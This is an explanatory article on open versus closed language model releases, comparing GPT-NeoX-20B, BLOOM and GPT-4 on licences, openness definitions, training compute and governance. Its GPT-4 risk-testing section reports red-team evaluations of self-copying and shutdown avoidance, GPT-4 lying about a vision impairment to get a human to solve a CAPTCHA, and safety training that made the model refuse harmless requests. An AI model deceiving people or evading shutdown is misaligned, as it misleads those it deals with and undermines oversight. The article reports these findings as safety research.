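# Open-source and closed-source language models: transparency, collaboration, access and safety from GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and GPT-4 to 2026

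## What is released when a language model is open or closed

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many coding assistants and translation tools. Developers differ in how much of a model they release. In 2022 EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, and BigScience, a project of more than a thousand researchers, put GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM online for anyone to download. In 2023 the company OpenAI released GPT-4 only as a service, so customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received text back. People call GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM open and GPT-4 closed. People have argued ever since about which kind of release makes models more transparent, improves them faster, gets better performance, reaches more people and does less harm.

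"Open" and "closed" are loose terms. A developer can publish some parts of a model and withhold the rest, and a licence can forbid some uses that the published files make possible.

### The parts of a model

The training data is a very large body of text that developers gather from web pages, books and computer code. Training code cleans this text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then feeds the tokens to a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. At each point in the text, the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the code adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the weights hold whatever the model has learned from the data. During training, developers save copies of the weights,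 called checkpoints. Most then fine-tune the model by training it further on new data, which can turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests.

Most users don't handle any of this directly. They use the model through a chat product or an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. The provider can add filters, monitor use and ban accounts. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that outsiders may not know which of these measures are in place, and so may mistake the effect of a filter for a property of the model.

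| Part | With it, an outsider can | Without it, an outsider cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | search for bias, private material or test questions in the text behind the model | tell reliably whether a good answer came from memory; repeat the training |
| Training code | see how the developer filtered the data and ran the training; reuse the method | check the developer's account of the method |
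| Final weights | run the model on owned or rented machines, examine its inner workings, fine-tune it freely, keep a copy | do anything with the model that its provider does not offer |
| Intermediate checkpoints | follow how an ability or a bias arose during training | see more than the end state |
| Documentation | learn the intended uses, known faults and test results | judge the model except by trial |
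| Service | use the model with no hardware and little skill | use it without setting up machines or finding another host |

In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) divide a model release into 17 components and sort releases into three classes. The lowest, "Open Model", includes the network's design, the final weights and basic documentation. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training, running and testing the model. "Open Science" adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and the intermediate checkpoints. They found that most developers publish only the design and the final weights.

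Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to afford the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated the hardware cost of running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its 405 billion weights fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. One H100, a processor that data centres commonly use for AI, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 when they wrote. Loading the model therefore takes 11 H100s, or 12 with room for long inputs, which cost about $300,000 without servers. Storing each weight in one byte lowers the minimum to eight processors and $200,000. The largest open models are now much larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, enough to fill 35 H100s at one byte each.

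Most people who want a large open model therefore rent it from a host, much as GPT-4's customers do, but they can change hosts. Renting an open model can also be cheaper. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues listed Llama 3.1 405B at $5 per million input tokens and GPT-4 at $10. Some small models can run on a personal computer instead.

### The range of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the standard classification, sorting systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open release lets outsiders audit and study more of a system but leaves its developer with less control. Comparing models requires somewhat different levels, because staged release is a timetable for moving along the scale, and hosted products and APIs often serve the same model.

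The most closed models are available only to their developers, and outsiders may not know they exist. Meta announced one such model, Behemoth, in 2025 as the largest of its Llama 4 models, but *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a 2026 survey by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, lists its weights as never released.

A developer can also limit access to selected users. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It put the related Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale at the same time, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable 5.1 is a typical API model. Customers can query it, build products on it and measure its behaviour, but they cannot examine its internals or keep a copy.

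They also depend on the provider to keep the service running. In *Deprecations*, its list of model retirements, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, barring safety or legal concerns, and sets 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the remaining versions of GPT-4. Governments can also cut off access. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) reports that a US Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline.

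Some APIs allow fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a variant of the model on them, and the weights stay on the provider's machines. Google has offered this as a full release for Gemini 3.8 Flash since 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

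A developer that makes a model's weights downloadable, as with Kimi K3, gives up most of its control over the model. Solaiman noted that misuse becomes hard to track and that users can weaken or disable the safety measures. Restricting downloads to approved people helps only partly, because any of them can share the files.

Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, is fully open. Ai2 publishes its weights, training code, full training dataset and checkpoints. Researchers have used these to insert new facts into the training data and observe how the model memorises and forgets them. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) cites this as an experiment that weights alone would not have allowed.

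This scale applies to individual models, not companies. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's weights, withheld GPT-3's, and released gpt-oss for download in 2025. RedMonk counted 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open "in some fashion", a category that ranges from Olmo to models released with heavy restrictions.

### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer publishes nothing else. "Open source" is an older and stricter term. For software, it means that anyone may read, change and share the code, and the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the accepted definition. The term was hard to apply to AI because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from source code that people write and others can edit.

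The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the definition, users of an open-source system must be free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these four freedoms usable in practice, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and must list where others can get any of the data that is available free or for a fee.

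The Open Source AI Definition therefore requires a description of the training data, but not always the data itself. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, another nonprofit, objected within days. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) argued that the public cannot reproduce the making of a system whose training set stays hidden, and that the Open Source Initiative had lowered its standard so that existing systems could meet it. Kühn did not claim to know what the right standard was, and thought it would take at least a decade to find out. Kühn thought the Initiative should have published recommendations and waited.

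The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies partly on legal grounds. Hospitals cannot publish patient records, and laws that permit training on a text often do not permit redistributing it. It argues that a rule requiring the release of all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The Initiative adds that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its original data, so they can exercise the freedom to modify without it.

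That second argument is stronger for modification than for study. Someone who wants to know whether a particular book or exam question was in a model's training data cannot find out from a general description, and must trust the developer to have described the data accurately. At least one model, Olmo, would have met a stricter rule, because it is released with its data. The legal argument is harder to rebut, but it justifies withholding only the data that a developer cannot legally share. The Initiative accepts this in its own answers, which say that developers must share any data that is free to share, although the definition's text requires only that they list it.

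Governments have since moved towards the narrower exception. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, approved a non-binding set of four labels. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires developers to share all the training data. "Open Source AI" lets them provide information about the data instead, but only where sharing the data is legally or technically impossible. The Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledged that this condition is tighter than its own. "Open Weights AI" covers open-weight models under an open-source licence, and "Weights Available AI" covers those with restrictions on use. People commonly call both kinds open-weight.

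Most of the well-known "open-source" models do not meet the 2024 definition. Volunteers who tested models against a draft of it passed five, including Olmo and EleutherAI's Pythia. Llama 2 from Meta, Grok from X, Phi-2 from Microsoft and Mixtral from the French company Mistral failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible terms, or both. The missing part is usually the training data, which developers withhold over copyright, consent and privacy. They also keep training details from competitors. Developers who publish only the weights still get much of the goodwill attached to the word "open", a practice critics call openwashing. James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI uses a milder term, "open distribution", for releasing weights without the rest.

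### Three kinds of licence

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT were written for software. They let anyone use, change, sell and pass on the work, as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence terms with it. GPT-NeoX-20B was released under Apache 2.0.

Use-restricted licences, the best known of which are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), grant similar rights but forbid certain uses, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user. BLOOM has such a licence, so White and colleagues class it as "source-available" rather than open. The Initiative's volunteers thought BLOOM would probably pass if its licence terms changed. These restrictions give a developer grounds to act against an abuser it has identified, but they don't help it find one, because it cannot see how people use the model on their own machines.

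Custom company licences vary most. Some forbid customers to train other models on the outputs, and Meta's Llama 2 licence requires any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separately. Terms can also differ within a model family. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a commercially restrictive licence, and Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that the unfamiliar and unclear drafting of restrictive model licences creates a legal risk that real open-source licences do not.

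The legal basis for all three kinds of licence is uncertain. Weights are numbers, closer to data than to code, and RedMonk notes that no settled law makes them subject to copyright. If copyright doesn't cover them, a licence that grants copyright permissions has nothing to grant. The Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects, has tried to fix this problem with OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence for models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA is adopting it for several model families. In August the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence, and RedMonk counted more than 90 messages in the debate that followed.

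### Access, disclosure and permission

Arguments about openness often treat three questions as one: whether outsiders can get the weights, what the developer has disclosed about the model, and what the law or a contract lets people do with it. The answers vary independently. Mixtral's weights can be downloaded under Apache 2.0, which is about as permissive as a license can be, but Mistral did not disclose the training data. BLOOM's developers documented their model far more fully, but its license permits less. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5, yet *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed. A closed developer could publish all of those details without releasing the weights.

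Permission is the easiest of the three to overlook, because people can download a model without it. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of models and 72% of datasets on the Hugging Face Hub, the main site for sharing models, had no licence. They also found people fine-tuning models released under restrictive licences and posting the results under Apache 2.0, which the original terms do not allow. A company that builds on such a model may believe it has rights that the person who posted it could not give.

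## How GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and GPT-4 were built and released

In early 2022, few people outside the largest AI companies could examine the inner workings of a large language model. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, had 175 billion weights, and customers could use it only through an API. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that dozens of large models existed by then, but the owners of nearly all of them offered access only through an API, shared them only on request or did not share them at all. The largest freely downloadable model had 13 billion weights, and another, with 11 billion, came with code that did not run.

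EleutherAI, with a small team, and BigScience, with hundreds of contributors, both set out to change this. OpenAI, by contrast, published less about how it made GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3.

### GPT-NeoX-20B

The GPT-NeoX-20B paper has seventeen authors. Sid Black led the development, and Stella Biderman was lead scientist and project manager. Some of the group had already built open models with 2.7 billion and 6 billion weights. The new model needed more hardware than volunteers could buy, so CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, provided twelve servers with a total of 96 NVIDIA A100 processors.

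A model of this size does not fit on one such processor during training, because the training code must store extra numbers for every weight to calculate how to adjust it. The team therefore split each copy of the model across eight processors. They trained twelve copies at the same time on different text and combined the adjustments after every step. Each step covered about 3.15 million tokens, and the full run took 150,000 steps.

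EleutherAI could not afford to try out different settings at full size, so it relied on what OpenAI had published about GPT-3. The network largely follows GPT-3's design. For the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, the team interpolated between the rates OpenAI had reported for models with 13 billion and 175 billion weights. Black and colleagues thought the resulting settings were almost certainly not the best possible. The paper's main text misprints the learning rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵. Readers can catch the error because the appendix prints the full configuration, which gives 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ and a final value one tenth as large, consistent with the schedule described in the text.

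EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, a dataset it had published in 2020. The Pile holds more than 825 gibibytes (about 886 gigabytes) of raw text from 22 named sources. Its academic part includes medical papers, patents and US court opinions. Its internet text comes from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and large web crawls, and its books come from three collections. It also includes film subtitles, chat logs, European Parliament proceedings, code from GitHub and emails from employees of the energy company Enron. GPT-3 was trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia, and OpenAI kept that dataset private. Black and colleagues called the difference in training data almost certainly the biggest unknown in any comparison between GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-3.

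The Pile contains duplicates, some of them deliberate, because its makers repeated certain sources to give them more weight. By 2022 most other developers had begun removing duplicates, and several papers had reported that this improved their models. EleutherAI trained on the Pile without removing them, for slightly more than one full pass, and saw no loss of accuracy on text it had held back for testing. It could not settle the disagreement, because none of the groups that reported an improvement had released the models behind their results. Black and colleagues still advised removing duplicates from the training data of any model used commercially, because models are more likely to leak text they have seen repeatedly.

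#### The layer-norm mistake

GPT-NeoX-20B has 44 layers, and each contains two blocks of arithmetic. The attention block brings in information from earlier in the text, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Before numbers enter a block, a step called layer normalisation rescales them to a manageable range, using some learned weights of its own. GPT-3 and most models of the time ran the two blocks one after the other. EleutherAI ran them side by side and added the results, which reduces traffic between processors and had made training about 15% faster in an earlier project. With *x* for the numbers entering a layer, the team meant the layer to compute

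x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₁(x))

so that both blocks shared one normalisation step, LN₁. An oversight in the code gave each block its own:

x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₂(x))

The team noticed the error too late to restart training. Later experiments on small models showed no difference in performance, but the team still reported the error "in the interest of transparency". The disclosure also explained why anyone who rebuilt the network from the intended design and loaded the published weights would have a set of weights left over.

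EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B's final weights, its training and testing code, and a checkpoint from every 1,000 training steps, which it hoped would help researchers study how a model changes as it learns. Running the model took two high-end consumer graphics cards or one workstation card, and fine-tuning it took considerably more hardware. Black and colleagues acknowledged that these requirements still excluded many people, and wrote that wide access to models also requires wide access to computing. They invited researchers without hardware to contact them.

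### EleutherAI's case against withholding weights

Black and colleagues called the release of GPT-NeoX-20B their paper's most important contribution. Most organisations that kept their models private said public access would cause harm. Black and colleagues disagreed and gave their reasons in the paper.

"GPT-NeoX-20B: An Open-Source Autoregressive Language Model" argues for open release on the grounds that researchers need models to examine, whether they study the harms of current models or how to keep future ones under control. Most of these researchers worked outside the few companies that had large models. The paper cites published studies that depended on earlier open releases as evidence that the benefit was already real. It predicts that open weights will particularly help research on AI safety, on how abilities grow as models get larger, and on interpretability. Interpretability researchers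 try to work out from the weights how a model produces its answers, which they cannot do through an API.

They also pointed out that people who argue for withholding large models want to keep others from using them but do not propose to stop doing so themselves. Black and colleagues thought that companies and governments rich enough to train a large model were far more likely to do large-scale harm with one than "a random individual". Keeping the weights private leaves the model with those same organisations.

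Another worry was that an open release would speed up the race to build more powerful systems. "GPT-NeoX-20B: An Open-Source Autoregressive Language Model" expected its own release to have little effect, because the organisations pushing hardest already had better models. It suggested that those organisations had benefited most from learning that larger models work at all, which everyone knew by 2022. The people who stood to gain from GPT-NeoX-20B were mainly those with less money and equipment.

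Black and colleagues argue that governments and companies are more dangerous than other users, but this doesn't show that letting only them use a model "will not prevent harm", as the paper's heading claims. Withholding a model could still prevent harm by everyone else, and how much depends on what the model can help a person do. Black and colleagues did not test this. The omission may not have mattered much for a model with 20 billion weights in 2022, since by their count twelve larger models of the same general type already existed.

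The argument about the race depends even more on GPT-NeoX-20B being behind the leading models, and it does not support releasing a model that is ahead of them. Its developers wrote that their reasoning "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and that anyone considering a similar step should think carefully about what to release, how and when.

### BLOOM

BLOOM grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 about how to use Jean Zay, a French supercomputer with close to 2,700 graphics processors. Thomas Wolf of the company Hugging Face was talking to Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the public bodies behind the machine. The three decided to train a very large language model in public, and GENCI granted the computing time. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the project's account of itself, the grant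 application named openness, inclusion and responsibility as guiding values.

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, but Akiki and colleagues could trace only 365 of them to something the project released. The 38 countries BigScience reports are where 308 of these contributors lived, and the largest group came from the United States. Contributors joined working groups on subjects such as data, engineering, evaluation and law. The project began with ten proposed groups and ended with 30.

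*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for building the model. Training costs and secrecy had shut most researchers out of developing large models, and the companies that did develop them trained mainly on English. BigScience wanted a model that worked in many languages, with data chosen by people who spoke them.

#### The ROOTS corpus

BigScience's training corpus, ROOTS, combines 498 datasets totalling 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. They then expanded the selection on the advice of language communities, from Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, which covers much of Africa, and from Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any group of three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they promised to choose its sources and guide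 its processing.

Volunteers identified 252 sources, many of them at events that BigScience ran with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Where it could, the project asked data owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission. Fluent speakers set the filters that removed spam and broken text in each language. Collecting text this way was slow and did not produce enough for a model of BLOOM's size, so BigScience took the remaining 38% of the corpus from OSCAR, a filtered version of a public web archive. It searched the OSCAR text for personal details such as social security numbers and deleted the ones it found.

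The text in the corpus is divided very unevenly among its 46 languages. English makes up about 30%, or 485 gigabytes. The 21 Niger-Congo languages, nearly half of the list, together make up about 0.4 gigabytes, or 0.03%. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes. Chinese is counted twice, once for each of its two writing systems. Readers can work this out because Le Scao and colleagues published the amount of text in each language.

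BigScience put 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS online and held back the others because of their licences, privacy risks or agreements with their owners. Researchers with a suitable project could apply to help analyse the full set. ROOTS is therefore less available than the Pile was when EleutherAI published it, although BigScience took more care over where the text came from. Letting everyone copy the whole corpus would have broken BigScience's promise to give data owners some control over their text.

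#### Training and release

Training BLOOM took about three and a half months on 384 A100 processors. One or two of them failed in a typical week, and spare servers took over. BigScience published a log of the problems it ran into.

BigScience had tested many design choices on smaller models first. In a trial with 104 billion weights, training was unstable until the team added an extra normalisation step near the start of the network. Further tests showed that this step also made a model worse at tasks it had seen no examples of. BigScience kept the step in BLOOM because a failed run would have been a much greater loss. By then it had also switched to a number format with a wider range, which may have been enough to fix the instability. Le Scao and colleagues admit that the extra step may therefore have weakened BLOOM unnecessarily. This disclosure is more useful than a bare description of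 the final design, because other teams can try training without the step.

BigScience originally planned to train BLOOM on a single pass over ROOTS, about 341 billion tokens. During training, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated data, for a total of 366 billion.

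BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022. The model has 176 billion weights, and five smaller versions have as few as 560 million. A model card describes the intended uses and known limits. The paper's title calls BLOOM "open-access", where EleutherAI had written "open-source", and this matches a difference in their licences. BigScience put the code under Apache 2.0, the same permissive licence that EleutherAI used, but released the weights under a Responsible AI Licence with 13 restrictions on use. It derived these restrictions from its ethical charter and the limits in the model card. The paper's abstract places the code under the Responsible AI Licence too, but the section on licensing lists separate licences for the code and the weights.

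To make its restrictions harder to avoid, BLOOM's licence defines derived works to include fine-tuned versions of the model and models trained by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Someone who uses BLOOM's outputs to train a separate model must therefore apply the restrictions to that model too, even if it contains none of BLOOM's weights.

### How BigScience made decisions

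BigScience worked by consensus. Before a group acted on a decision, it was supposed to address the concerns of everyone the decision affected and everyone with relevant expertise. Most discussion was in writing so that people in different time zones could take part. The chairs of the working groups met by video every two weeks to keep each other informed. Participants in any group could read nearly all working documents.

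The ethical charter's drafters found that people reacted strongly when discussing values. To keep the discussion moving, the drafters alternated live meetings with written comments. Few people engaged until there was a draft to criticise. The drafters used a questionnaire to adopt the final version. It reached people who had no time for the debate, but gave them less room to object to particular points.

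Consensus was hard to combine with a deadline, and the training data had to be ready by a certain date because the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period. Ideally, one group would have settled the rules for handling data, then another would have looked for sources, and then a third would have started cleaning the text. There was no time for this, so the groups worked in parallel, with mixed results. BigScience had also hoped to set up an international organisation to look after the data, but did not finish it before training began.

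BigScience never became a legal entity. Akiki and colleagues think this made it easier for employees of technology companies to join as individuals, because they did not need managers to approve a formal partnership. It also kept out companies with cautious legal departments. The project could not pay contributors or buy licences for data, so each task depended on the goodwill and spare time of whoever had taken it on.

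BLOOM was a public project in its funding and membership, but a private company, Hugging Face, kept it on schedule. When the groups could not reach a decision in time, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to solve the problem. It also employed two programme managers for the project, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues write that it is "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved what it did without this help.

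In a survey at the end, participants rated communication within their own groups highly and communication between groups much lower. People who had joined late found it hard to orient themselves. Several disliked the dominance of English, and most of those who suggested changes wanted more steering, more funding or the chance to join earlier. Almost 70% said they would take part in a follow-up. Only 24 people answered, and those who had stopped participating were probably the least likely to reply.

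Akiki and colleagues accept that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model by filtering an existing web dataset. BigScience's larger effort also produced at least 16 further papers, a reusable licence, tools for preparing data, and follow-up projects on computer code and library collections. Whether BigScience was efficient depends on whether one counts these. It used many more people than were needed to train one model. EleutherAI had trained one with a team of 17, although its network was about one ninth of the size.

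### GPT-4

OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022, a month after BigScience released BLOOM. It then tested and adjusted the model before launching it on 14 March 2023. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4 immediately, with a limit on messages, while developers who wanted the API joined a waiting list. OpenAI's rules barred customers from using its models for high-risk government decisions, such as those in policing and asylum, and from offering legal or health advice with them. These rules resemble the restrictions in BLOOM's licence, but OpenAI could monitor what customers did and close their accounts, which BigScience could not do.

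OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) comes with a system card, a document on the model's risks and what OpenAI did to reduce them. Together they explain much of what GPT-4 does but very little of how OpenAI made it.

#### Exams and predictions

The report's best-known results are exam scores. GPT-4 passed a simulated US bar exam with a score around the top 10% of human candidates, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 did badly in some other areas, ranking in the lowest 5% of competitors on a programming-contest site.

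Scores like these mean less if the model has seen the questions in training. OpenAI searched its training data for the exam questions, ran each exam again without the ones it found, and reported the lower of the two scores. It also disclosed that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, in the training data, and it left that test out of its results. EleutherAI made a similar admission about layer normalisation, which anyone can check by reading GPT-NeoX-20B's code and finding the two normalisation steps. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's disclosure this way because only OpenAI can search GPT-4's training data.

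The most technical part of the report concerns prediction. OpenAI had the same problem as EleutherAI, since a very large run costs too much to repeat with different settings. It dealt with this by making small models behave as reliable guides to large ones. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and it tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computation. OpenAI fitted the curve

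L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. It fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after the main run began, and without looking at any of its results, the team extended the curve to GPT-4's scale. The final loss landed very close to the prediction.

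OpenAI similarly forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This scientific result matters for safety because a developer that can forecast a model's abilities can prepare for them. But outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, which it chose because none of that code was in the training data. It published the form of the curve but not the fitted values of a, b and c. The charts show computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot tell how much computation any of the models used.

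#### Risk testing

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4, meaning to look for dangerous behaviour in it. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. They tested early versions with few safeguards and later ones with more.

Some testers compared GPT-4 with search engines on questions about acquiring unconventional weapons. In some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without making it less accurate. Many other answers were too vague to use or contained errors that would have hindered an attacker. Cybersecurity testers found that the model could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It could write convincing fraudulent emails if given background on the target.

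The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, gather money and avoid shutdown, and found it ineffective at this. In one test, the model asked a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The Center could not fine-tune the model and did not have the version that OpenAI launched, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need tests with both fine-tuning and the launched version.

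OpenAI also acknowledged that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and it thought its choice of people had shaped which risks they noticed. It said it had picked the examples in the system card to illustrate problems, so they do not show how often each problem occurs.

OpenAI described its safety training more fully than the rest of its training. Human raters scored sample answers, and the company used the scores to steer the model. But the instructions to raters were sometimes too loose, and the model came to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. OpenAI therefore added a second signal by having a copy of GPT-4 classify each answer using a written set of categories, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or an answer with forbidden content. Training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones.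 Neither EleutherAI nor BigScience describes testing or training of this kind for its own model, so the closed release documented the risk of misuse better than the open ones did.

#### What OpenAI withheld

The report has only one short passage on almost everything else. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the type of network that nearly all language models use. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, using public data and data licensed from other companies, and then fine-tuned it with human feedback. The company gave no further details of the model's size or design, the hardware, the amount of computation, the dataset or the training method. It cited competition from other developers and the risks of models at this scale.

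OpenAI did not say which details it withheld for competitive reasons and which for safety. The two reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. A rival could profit from almost any technical detail. Safety is a plausible reason to withhold a training method that would help others build a dangerous model, but a much weaker reason to withhold the names of data suppliers. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding information about the model, so it is unclear whether it would have kept the weights private on the same grounds.

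OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3. It had not released GPT-3's weights when EleutherAI was building GPT-NeoX-20B, but it had published the model's size, learning rates and number of tokens per step, and EleutherAI copied or adapted all of these. GPT-4's report contains no comparable details. Knowledge still passed from EleutherAI to OpenAI through Leo Gao and Ben Wang, who both co-wrote the GPT-NeoX-20B paper and appear in the credits for GPT-4, Gao for work on data and Wang for work on the attention mechanism.

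In the same passage, OpenAI said it was "committed to independent auditing of our technologies", but named no auditor and set no date. Its commitment to consultation was clearer. It planned to share further technical details with additional outsiders, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, leaving the final decision to OpenAI.

### Estimating the computation behind each model

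The effect of these disclosures is easy to see in a simple calculation. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and researchers often use it to compare the scale of models. For a network that uses all its weights on every token, a good approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To predict a token, the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six operations per weight for each token.

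Black and colleagues give 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens, or 472.5 billion tokens. Le Scao and colleagues give 366 billion. The results are:

- GPT-NeoX-20B: 6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (472.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²² operations
- BLOOM: 6 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ operations
- GPT-4: 6 × (undisclosed) × (undisclosed)

BLOOM took about seven times as much computation to train as GPT-NeoX-20B, but it was trained on only about two tokens per weight, compared with about 24 for GPT-NeoX-20B. That made BLOOM the kind of model that DeepMind's researchers had just described as too large for its data.

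The estimates can be checked against hardware records. EleutherAI's 96 processors each performed about 117 trillion operations a second for 1,830 hours, or 7.4 × 10²² operations in total. That is about 30% above the estimate. The published configuration suggests that the difference comes from a memory-saving method in which the training code discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later, adding roughly two operations per weight and token. With eight operations instead of six, the formula gives 7.6 × 10²². BLOOM's run used 1.08 million processor-hours, with each processor performing at most 156 trillion operations a second, so the total cannot have exceeded about 6.1 × 10²³. The estimate for BLOOM is below that limit.

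Neither method works for GPT-4. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's *OpenAI* (2024), an item-by-item record from researchers at Stanford, lists the size of the data, the amount of computation, the number and type of processors and the length of training as undisclosed more than a year after launch. It records that OpenAI named the hardware's owner, Microsoft Azure, but that does not help with the calculation.

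Only outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute exist. The research group Epoch AI puts it at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would be some 54 times BLOOM's total and 370 times GPT-NeoX-20B's. Even if that estimate is correct, it gives only the product of parameters and training tokens, about 3.5 × 10²⁴, and not the model's size. GPT-4 could have 350 billion parameters and have been trained on 10 trillion tokens, or have a trillion parameters and have been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The range of possible sizes is wider still if GPT-4 uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many later models do.

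The open projects published enough data for outsiders to compare their energy use and emissions. Training BLOOM used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, about ten times GPT-NeoX-20B's 44. It caused only slightly more carbon dioxide emissions, about 25 tonnes against 21, because France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while EleutherAI's servers were in Illinois, where coal and gas supplied over 60%. The Foundation Model Transparency Index lists GPT-4's energy use and emissions as undisclosed.

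### The three releases compared

| | GPT-NeoX-20B | BLOOM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Final weights and a checkpoint from every 1,000 steps | Final weights, in six sizes | None |
| Code | Training and testing | Training, testing and data preparation | A framework for testing models, OpenAI Evals |
| Training data | The Pile, already public, with all 22 sources named | 223 of 498 datasets public; researchers could apply to work with the full set | A mention of public and licensed data |
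| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Responsible AI Licence with 13 use restrictions for the weights; Apache 2.0 for the code | None for the weights; OpenAI's usage policies for the service |
| Funding | Processors from CoreWeave | French public computing grant, with staff from Hugging Face | OpenAI, with computing infrastructure from Microsoft |
| Reason given | Researchers outside large companies need weights to study safety and the workings of models | Cost and secrecy had excluded most researchers, and most models favoured English | Competition and safety, as reasons for withholding technical details |

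## Audits that score what developers disclose

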